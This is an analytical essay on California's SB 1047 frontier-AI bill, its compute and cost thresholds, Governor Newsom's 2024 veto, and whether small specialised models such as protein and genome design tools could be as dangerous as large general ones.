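# Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 and the objection that small AI models can be more dangerous

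## Which AI models would SB 1047 have covered, and what did it ask of their developers?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent rare but very large harms, such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that a rule based on a model's cost and size could miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. The weight of that objection depends on which models the bill covered, which it defined by the amount of computation used to train them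 and the cost of that computation.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through training data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, the size at which the bill began to regulate cluster operators, would take about eleven and a half days to reach that total at full theoretical speed.

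Such a count is useful because a developer knows its compute budget in advance, and the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model yet to test. Larger training runs had also generally produced more capable general models (models for a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots), so a run of unprecedented size gave some reason to expect abilities that nobody had seen before. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure.

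Legislators knew that compute was only a proxy for danger. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. They thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause the kind of catastrophe the bill addressed. They added that better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, and that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, so a fixed threshold could cover too few models or too many. The European Union had already chosen a lower threshold of 10^25.

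### The final test

The text that reached the governor, the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, if that compute cost more than $10 million.

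Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. Whether newly trained or fine-tuned, a model would have been covered only if it met both the operations threshold and the cost threshold. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so salaries and data would not have counted, and owning its chips would not have lowered a company's calculated cost.

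Whether the operations threshold or the cost threshold determined coverage depended on the price of compute. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a June 2024 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, cites rough estimates from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. At the lower price, a model needed about 1.4×10^26 operations before its compute cost $100 million, so the cost threshold determined whether it was covered. As chips became cheaper, the number of operations needed to reach that threshold would rise each year.

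Below the fine-tuning threshold, the bill used the category "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies altered without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who crossed the threshold became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. A fine-tuner who did not cross it had none of these duties, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

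Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million was therefore neither a covered model nor, unless it was also combined with other software, a derivative. The drafters probably did not mean to free the original developer from responsibility for cheap modifications, since the bill also required the developer's safety testing to consider post-training changes in general, but a court would have had to resolve the question.

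### Four models put to the test

Clark's two prices, $70 million and $110 million per 10^26 operations, are enough to run some cases through the definitions.

A general model trained with 2×10^26 operations, using compute that costs between $140 million and $220 million, would meet both tests, and its developer would bear every duty in the bill. If the price of compute fell below $50 million per 10^26 operations, a new model of the same size would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover it.

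Suppose another company spends $12 million on fine-tuning that model, enough for between 1.1×10^25 and 1.7×10^25 operations. The spending exceeds the $10 million minimum, but the computation is well below 3×10^25 operations, so the result is a derivative and the company that trained the original keeps the duty of care. To become the developer of a new covered model, the second company would have to spend roughly $21 million to $33 million.

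The fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models, so it would not have reached a model trained with 10^25 operations, however much it was later fine-tuned. If the developer of such a model had published its weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone could download and modify, a company could have fine-tuned it with another 5×10^25 operations, at a cost of $35 million to $55 million. That much fine-tuning would have created a new covered model if the original had been covered. Here it would not even have counted as fine-tuning, because the bill defined the term as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative.

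The only remaining way the model could be covered is if the original and later training count as a single run, with the 10^26 threshold applied to the sum. The definition does not settle whether to add them. Even if a regulator did, the total here would be 6×10^25, which is below the threshold. A company could add almost 9×10^25 operations to such a model, at a cost of roughly $63 million to $99 million, before it mattered whether the two were added. This was the bill's largest loophole for modified models, and it applied regardless of how dangerous the new training data were.

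A biology model, such as one that designs proteins, might be trained with 2×10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the bill's computing threshold, at a cost of perhaps $2 million. The bill would not have covered it, whatever it could do.

### What developers had to do

Before training a model that met the test, a company had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut down the model and any derivatives under its control, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards, with a redacted copy for the public. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a loosely supervised AI system, or harms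 of similar gravity. The company could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement, and the company had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for later violations. For the 2×10^26 model above, a first penalty could have come to between $14 million and $22 million. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

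The bill's whistleblower protections were its only provisions that reached models below the coverage threshold. They would have barred developers of covered models from silencing or punishing an employee who reported to the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model". An engineer at a large laboratory would therefore have been protected when reporting a small biology model. The bill gave no such protection to engineers at companies that built only small models, and it imposed no safety duties on those companies for the Attorney General to enforce.

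### Who could move the line

From 1 January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the operations thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to take account of technical developments and the scientific literature, and to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. On paper, this addressed the committee's worry that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day become dangerous.

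In practice, the agency's power over the compute threshold was mainly a power to raise it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amounts, which moved only with inflation. If the agency had found good evidence of danger in 10^25 models and lowered the threshold to match, the $100 million condition would still have excluded them, because such a model cost $7 million to $11 million at Clark's prices. Raising the threshold would have taken effect at once. The Assembly committee saw part of this problem in June and concluded that only a new act of the legislature could fix it. The bill also told the agency to weigh the compute behind *covered* models that looked likely to cause harm, evidence that by definition leaves out small models. Scientific papers and comments from outside experts could have filled the gap,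 but the agency could have done little with them.

### How the test changed

The bill did not begin with this test. Its definitions went through four main forms in 2024.

| Version | Newly trained model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to expect similar or greater general performance | Always a derivative |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | A derivative unless fine-tuning used over 25 per cent of the original model's compute |
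| Late June | As on 5 June, with a state body able to revise the operations figure from 2027 | A new covered model at 3×10^25 operations |
| August | As in late June | A new covered model at 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

Early drafts could also cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March text, describes a criterion that included any model with similar expected performance on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was more exact, covering a model if its training compute was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

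According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the words "in 2024" were there to let the bill keep up as researchers found ways to get the same performance from less compute. They fixed a level of ability, so the compute needed to trigger the law would have fallen over time. The Senate committee treated the words as a leftover from drafting and recorded Wiener's agreement to delete them, but they remained in the April text, and in June Mowshowitz still read the clause as fixing a level of ability.

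The clause would have only partly met Newsom's later objection. It would have covered an efficient general model that matched the largest models of 2024 on a smaller budget. But the April text measured performance with benchmarks for the general performance of leading models, and a protein-design model would do badly on tests of law, coding and school mathematics. The April bill, like the final one, would therefore not have covered a dangerous specialised model.

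The Senate passed the bill with the clause still in it on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. Opponents were already attacking the clause by then. The newsletter From the New World complained that it relied on unspecified benchmarks and undercut Senator Scott Wiener's assurance that the bill would spare startups. His office had given that assurance on the day the bill was introduced, promising in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the duties would not apply to startups with "less potent models". MultiState reported a related fear that the clause would eventually cover small models that only matched the general ability of a very large 2024 model and were far behind the best models of their own time.

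Wiener gave way at a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, where he announced the $100 million condition and said, "we're not looking to cover folks who are creating smaller models". The amended text of 5 June added the condition and deleted the similar-performance clause. MultiState attributes the change to the concerns of industry groups. Wiener had said in May that he was reconsidering the definition after meeting open-source developers, startups and academics. In a later interview with Lawfare, he credited good-faith engagement from Anthropic and the code-hosting company GitHub, among others, for changes to the bill as a whole. These accounts don't identify any organisation that asked for the deletion, but it is fairly clear that the pressure came from people who built or invested in AI, many of them speaking for small developers.

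Some supporters were dismayed by the change. Mowshowitz wrote that the bill had previously grown stronger with time and would now grow weaker. He also hoped this would matter little in practice, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a single model. That is a fair point if the danger always appears first in the most expensive model, but it doesn't apply to a cheap model that is dangerous for some other reason.

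Later in June the Assembly committee also removed the "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim for a large model if it had reasonable assurance that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to make this judgement before training, when there was no model to examine, and the committee agreed. Mowshowitz had valued the exemption because it spared harmless models the bill's requirements. The April bill had provisions to cover capable models below the threshold and to exempt harmless models above it. By the end of June both were gone, and the only replacement was the agency's power to revise the operations figure.

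The committee was also uneasy about fine-tuning. The 5 June text required a fine-tuner to know how much compute the original developer had used, and the committee replaced this with a fixed figure of 3×10^25. Its staff then pointed out that any such figure was a poor guide to danger. According to leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is roughly one 65-millionth of that training data. This comparison does not prove that light fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous, because a change in behaviour is far from a new ability to build weapons. But it shows that the legislature chose 3×10^25 without evidence that danger began near it, and the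 staff acknowledged that the figure would need revising as evidence came in.

The August amendments mostly narrowed the bill further. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which no agency could change, and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

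The Assembly passed this version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the 48 supporters. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again. It approved the changes on 29 August by 30 votes to 9, according to the action list in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September.

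## What did Newsom's veto message argue?

Newsom returned SB 1047 to the State Senate with a three-page letter. He devoted two sentences to his objection about small models. He also made other complaints, some of which conflict with that objection, and concessions that limit his overall argument.

### The letter in order

Newsom (2024) began *SB 1047 Veto Message* by writing that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took the responsibility to regulate them seriously. He praised other AI bills from that year, which dealt with "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work.

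He then asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that by covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models", the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous, or more so.

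Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether an AI system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Newsom then conceded major points. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

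These concessions limit the arguments Newsom could make. A critic who thinks AI catastrophes are a fantasy, or a matter for Washington, can reject SB 1047 without proposing an alternative. Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* makes this point about compute thresholds, arguing that sceptics who complain that a law cannot separate dangerous models from safe ones need not propose anything better, because they would be happy with no law. Newsom could not take that position because he had accepted the aim, the urgency and the state's authority. He could object only to the bill's design, its cost and the evidence behind it.

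### Cost and compute, or actual risk

SB 1047's threshold determined which developers had to assess their models before release, and the assessment itself concerned actual risk. The bill therefore did not force the choice that Newsom described.

Heim and Koessler (2024) had defended a two-step design of this kind in May, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude measure. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, which tends to bring greater ability and, in turn, more risk, but each link is loose. Tests of a model's abilities would track risk better but come too late to serve as a first filter, so they recommended using compute to pick out models for closer study. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users. Transformer's *Abandon compute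 thresholds at your peril*, a reply to Newsom, adds that without a filter the state would have to order expensive tests of every new model, which startups could least afford.

Newsom's complaint still has some force against the bill as it stood, because cost and compute determined much of the burden on harmless large models. SB 1047 lost its exemption for those models in June, so a developer whose model passed every test would still have needed audits, compliance statements and a shutdown capability. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to trigger scrutiny, but thought developers should be able to drop any precautions that later proved unnecessary.

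The claim about "basic functions" fits the bill's text less well. The bill's duties fell on developers and cluster operators, so a shop that used a finished model to answer customers' emails would have had none. A weaker version of the claim is defensible, because the bill could have affected the shop indirectly. The shop could not have used a model that a developer withheld for fear of misuse, and it might have paid higher prices to cover the cost of the developer's audits.

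Newsom was right that the bill ignored where a system is used, but rules based on setting suit a different kind of harm. A hospital or bank chooses where to install a system, so the state can set rules for hospitals and banks. Someone who wants a chatbot's help making a pathogen can ask at home, and no list of high-risk settings would include homes.

### The small-models argument as numbered steps

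Newsom's two sentences compress a longer argument. Written out in full, it runs:

1. SB 1047 places safety duties only on the largest and most expensive models.
2. Smaller, specialised models may become as dangerous as those models, or more so.
3. The bill may therefore leave some of the most dangerous models without safety duties.
4. The public could nevertheless come to believe that the law had dangerous AI under control.
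5. This mistaken belief would do more harm than the duties on large models would prevent.
6. The state is therefore better off without the bill.

Newsom stated the claims about the bill's scope, small models and public belief, and he clearly meant the reader to infer the gap in coverage. He never stated the comparison of harms in step 5. Without that comparison, the argument shows that the bill is incomplete but gives no reason to prefer having no bill.

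The claim about scope is true of the bill's safety duties, except for modified copies of covered models. But small models were still subject to other law. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the common law of torts, which lets injured people sue for carelessness, already required AI developers to take reasonable care. SB 1047 left that law in place, so small developers avoided only the obligation to test, document and report before anything went wrong.

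Newsom's claim about dangerous small models is a prediction about what "may" happen, and he named no such model, incident or study. He also left unclear whether he meant danger from what a model can do, as with a small protein-design model, or from where it is used, as with a small model that runs part of an electrical grid. The journalists Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, took him in the second sense, giving electrical grids and medical records as examples. That reading fits the letter's next paragraph, on high-risk environments, but fits the comparison with SB 1047 less well. The bill was about catastrophes, and a model that mishandles medical records does real harm but is as dangerous as the models the bill covered only if it threatens harm on that scale.

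The words "smaller, specialized" also do not clearly cover small general models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that developers are quickly compressing advanced abilities into compact models that run on consumer devices. That would leave another gap below the threshold, which a rule written for biology models would not close.

If Newsom's prediction is right, the bill does have a gap. Lawyers call a rule under-inclusive if it misses some of the cases it exists to catch, and over-inclusive if it catches cases it has no reason to catch. Most rules that rely on a simple measure do both. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's account of rules, gives the drinking age of 21 as an example of an under-inclusive rule, because some people over 21 cannot drink responsibly. On Schauer's view, such exceptions do not by themselves make a rule defective, but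 they raise the question of whether to keep or revise it. The answer depends on how large the gap is, which Newsom's "may" does not indicate.

### Would the bill have given a false sense of security?

Newsom's remark about false security would count against the bill only if Californians knew about the law, believed that it covered more than it did, and acted on that belief. They might, for instance, take fewer precautions with small models or press legislators less hard for further rules. Newsom offered no poll and no comparison with an earlier safety law that had this effect.

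A partial safety law could plausibly make people feel safer than they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI rules through computer chips, warns that policies that ignore people's efforts to evade them may create false security and so delay stronger alternatives. This warning isn't backed by measurements either, and it concerns deliberate evasion more than models that a law never tried to cover. Surveys of what people believe a partial safety law covers would be better evidence, as would a record of whether legislatures lose interest in the subject after passing one.

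Even if the effect is real, it has to be large enough to matter. Suppose that large models account for an expected harm L and small models for an expected harm S. The bill removes a fraction r of L, while false security raises S by a fraction c. Ignoring every other effect, the bill leaves the public worse off only if

c × S > r × L.

If, to use invented numbers, large models would cause 60 units of harm and small models 40, a bill that halves the harm from large models prevents 30 units. Complacency would have to raise the harm from small models by more than 75 per cent to cancel that out. If large models would cause only 20 units and small models 80, the bill prevents 10 units, and a rise of more than 12.5 per cent would be enough. The false-security claim therefore depends on the claim about small models, because the larger their share of the danger, the less complacency it takes to make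 the bill harmful. Newsom did not estimate that share or how much complacency the bill would cause.

If a partial law can make the public complacent, the AI laws Newsom signed could do so too, given how his office advertised them. On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) described the 17 AI bills he had signed that month (it lists 18) as "the most comprehensive legislative package in the nation" on the industry. The bills dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks and health insurance decisions. As his office summarised them, none required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

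If false security were the only problem, the state could have taken the much smaller step of telling people plainly which models the law did not cover.

### The clause about innovation

Newsom wrote that small models may prove equally dangerous "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". As written, this means that the danger of small models curtails innovation, which makes little sense.

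He most likely meant that the bill would slow useful work on large models without addressing other dangers. The lost innovation can be added to the comparison above as K, measured on the same scale as the harms. The bill then does more harm than good when c × S + K is greater than r × L. If K is large enough, this is true even if small models are harmless and nobody is complacent, so on this reading the argument depends mostly on the size of K. Newsom gave no figure for the lost innovation and called it only "potential".

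The words could also mean that extending the rules to small models would curtail innovation. In that case Newsom was rejecting the most obvious fix for the gap he had just described. The letter doesn't make clear which he meant, but under the second reading neither a law limited to large models nor one that also covered small models would satisfy him.

### Wider coverage or narrower coverage?

Newsom objected that the bill covered too little, because it left out small models, and too much, because it applied to basic functions. Both objections can be true of one rule, but they call for opposite changes. Press coverage conflated them. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) opens by reporting that he had found the bill "insufficiently broad", despite its title.

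| Newsom's complaint | Fault in the bill | Change that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous small, specialised models escape | Under-inclusive | Extend the duties to such models, or add a test based on ability or subject area |
| Strict standards reach basic functions of large systems | Over-inclusive | Exempt large models that prove harmless, or regulate uses |
| The setting of use plays no part | Both | Add rules for high-risk uses |
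| No trajectory analysis | Too little evidence | Carry out the study, then revise the thresholds |

A legislature could make several of these changes at once. Arnold, Bullock and two colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI recommended a similar approach in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, their 2025 response to a draft by the experts Newsom appointed after the veto. They advised California to keep compute thresholds as a first filter and combine them with exemptions, tiered duties, more than one definition of a covered model, and tests of what models can do. An exemption would address the objection that the thresholds cover too many models, and a second definition could cover a small biology model.

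Rules based on how and where people use AI would answer Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored the setting, but they would not necessarily be less burdensome. Dean Ball, who supported the veto, warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that American policymakers count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure, so rules for "high-stakes" uses could reach much of the economy. A governor worried about burdens on basic functions would have reason to be careful with such rules. They would also do little about small models with dangerous abilities, because malicious users don't disclose what they are using a model for.

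### What would justify having no law?

Neither charge supports a veto without a further premise. Apart from false security and cost, two candidates deserve attention, and Newsom argued for neither.

One is substitution. If a person whom a large model refuses to help could get the same help from a small one, rules for large models would prevent little harm, and r in the comparison above would fall towards zero. This is the best argument from dangerous small models against regulating large ones, but it needs more than Newsom's premise. The small model has to enable the *same* harm, be available to the same people, and be about as easy for them to use. A protein-design model that only trained biologists can operate is no substitute for a chatbot that coaches a beginner. The bill would still have protected against any harm that only the largest models make possible.

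The other is displacement, the idea that a flawed law would stand in the way of a better one. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, argued that the veto could lead to more pragmatic safety policies. Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next* rejected passing a minimal bill and building on it later, because nobody had yet made clear what benefit it would bring. Displacement would be a respectable reason for a veto if a better law were likely to arrive soon, but the drawbacks of waiting also have to be considered. Kohler and Klaus describe the interval as a return to tort law, with companies using their own judgement and courts assigning liability afterwards. Newsom had just said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to a California Assembly analysis. That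 does not show what he expected in 2024, but the wait did not produce the broader coverage that his small-models argument called for.

### The missing "trajectory analysis"

Newsom never defined "empirical trajectory analysis", but he most likely meant a study of how quickly AI systems have gained abilities and what they will probably be able to do next. Such a study would help a legislature decide where to set a threshold. Newsom could reasonably ask for one, since the Assembly's own staff had doubted that danger began at 10^26.

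The bill's yearly revision of the compute thresholds was meant to use that kind of evidence. Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve each revision, but not that the governor would appoint five of its nine members. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body then writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of evidence-based work. The bill as passed required developers to consider that institute's guidance and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it. Newsom did not mention the fixed $100 million cost condition, which the yearly revisions could not lower and which would have been a good reason to veto the bill.

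His standard of evidence also shifts. He wanted guardrails in place before any catastrophe, which means acting on forecasts, yet he praised rules for "specific, known risks" and work on "demonstrable risks". His letter gave no evidence that the dangerous small models he warned about were either kind of risk. If the bill needed a trajectory analysis before it could regulate large models, his prediction about small ones needed one too.

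On the same day, Newsom commissioned the analysis. His office announced that three academics would help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published Kohler and Klaus's commentary. Newsom also signed SB 896, a bill on the state's use and study of generative AI. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 896 Signing Message* that California's Office of Emergency Services had been working with "frontier model companies" on risks to energy infrastructure. He told the office to study water systems next, then communications.

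The academics' brief was to analyse "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks", meaning the most advanced general models, the kind SB 1047 set out to regulate. The announcement does not mention small or specialised models. The group suggested in its June 2025 report that training compute might be the "most attractive option" for deciding which developers to regulate, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

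## Can small specialised models be as dangerous as the largest general ones?

Newsom did not name the specialised models he considered dangerous. The strongest candidates come from biology, where researchers now use fairly small models to design proteins and even complete viral genomes. A well-known warning came from chemistry two years before the veto. A design has to be made before it can harm anyone, so a fair comparison with the largest general models has to consider who could turn the design into a weapon, and with what help.

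### What biological design tools do

In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data". Much of that data describes proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. The order of the amino acids largely determines the chain's folded shape, and the shape determines much of what the protein does.

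AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its string of amino acids. Design tools work in the opposite direction. A user specifies a shape, or a molecule for the protein to bind, and the tool proposes strings that should meet that specification. Protein language models such as ESM3 learn patterns from large collections of natural proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and can fill in missing parts of a protein. Genome language models such as Evo do the same with DNA.

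The features that make these tools useful also make some of them risky. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives two examples. EVEscape estimates which mutations would help a viral protein escape antibodies. Vaccine developers can use the estimates to prepare for new variants, but a malicious user could use them to make a virus more dangerous. ESM3 can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but it still works, which helps protein engineers and could also disguise a toxin. Lee and colleagues think the many tools that only display, label or analyse existing biological data add little to the risk.

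A biological tool typically outputs a string of letters or a set of scores, not instructions for obtaining materials, growing a virus or planning an attack.

### How much compute they use

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that AI-enabled biological tools generally needed about a hundredth of the training compute of general models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Where developers gave enough information to estimate training compute, estimates ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. The largest biology-specific runs still used about a hundredth of the compute of leading general models.

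| Threshold or model | Training operations | Share of the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's compute threshold | 10^26 | 100% |
| Largest biology-specific models in the 2026 survey | About 10^24 | About 1% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from 2023 | 6×10^23 | 0.6% |
| Biology threshold in the 2023 executive order | 10^23 | 0.1% |
| ESM2-15B, a protein language model from 2022 | 10^22 or more | 0.01% or more |

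These models would also have fallen below SB 1047's cost threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions of dollars.

Biology models will not reach the threshold soon either. Their training compute grew an average of 8- to 10-fold a year in the six years to 2024, but Epoch AI later found that this growth had slowed. Compute for the largest protein language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. For the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, it had grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2022, from a starting point roughly a tenth as high. At those rates, protein language models would take about three and a half years to go from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and specialised protein models would take almost nine years to get there from 10^23. The margins of error are wide, but on any of these estimates a law with a single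 threshold of 10^26 would leave out biology models for years.

### The separate threshold for biology

The federal government dealt with this gap before California's legislators began work on SB 1047. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identifies one model above the lower threshold at the time, xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of that threshold.

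The order needed a second, lower threshold because 10^26 would have missed every biology model then in existence, including any that could help to make a weapon. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it was in force when Newsom wrote his veto message. SB 1047 used the order's larger figure and had no equivalent of the smaller one. A legislature that shared Newsom's worry about specialised models could have adopted both.

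It would have been an imperfect fix, because the word "primarily" left out models trained on a mixture of text and biological data. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model that Meta trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and gene databases. It probably fell outside the order's biology rule. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens of data. The roughly seven billion protein sequences in the main public databases, at a few hundred amino acids each, would come to perhaps two trillion tokens. Such a model could therefore have learned from all of them without being "primarily" biological.

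More fundamentally, compute may be a poor guide to danger in biology. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general models, were unsure whether the same reasoning held for biology, where researchers had published little on how performance grows with compute and where data quality mattered much more. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from GovAI, the research centre where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper, also calls it an open question how well compute tracks the capability and risk of such tools.

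The evidence since then is mixed but leans towards the sceptics. Protein language models have clearly gained from scale, and xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most of its benchmark tasks. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review based partly on expert interviews, found that purpose-built tools still outperformed large biological foundation models on specific tasks. In one comparison, general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene would be, although further training might close the gap. Epoch AI's 2026 survey concluded that data availability and quality limited progress more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for the abilities most relevant to misuse.

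A threshold of 10^23 would therefore catch the biggest biology models, which need not be the most dangerous. It would also reach universities, which produce the large majority of published biology models. At the prices Jack Clark gave in 2024, 10^23 operations cost between $70,000 and $110,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A duty to file a report might be reasonable at that scale, but SB 1047's package of annual independent audits, shutdown capabilities and signed compliance statements would be hard to justify for an academic group whose model predicts how enzymes work.

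So Newsom was right that compute could not identify dangerous specialised models, but that does not make compute a bad measure for general models, whose abilities are much more strongly related to scale. A rule for biological tools would have to be based on what a tool can do or on the data its developers trained it on.

### What specialised tools have achieved so far

In the most impressive demonstration to date, a team at Stanford University used the Evo genome language models to design complete genomes for a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. *Science* published the results in August 2026. According to *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视* (Zhang, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the team started from ΦX174, a phage that biologists know well. They generated hundreds of candidate genomes, tested them in the laboratory and found 16 that worked. Some of these performed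 about as well as their natural relatives, and some overcame the defences of two strains of *E. coli* that resisted ΦX174.

This shows that a model far below the 10^26 line can help to design a working virus. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* reports fears that others could misuse the technique. The result is still a long way from a human pathogen. Phages do not infect people, ΦX174 has one of the smallest and best-understood genomes in biology, and fewer than one design in ten worked, even though specialists had chosen and tested them. Evo 2's developers also excluded certain viral sequences from its training data. That protection is limited because, as Epoch AI points out in its 2026 survey, anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further on the missing material.

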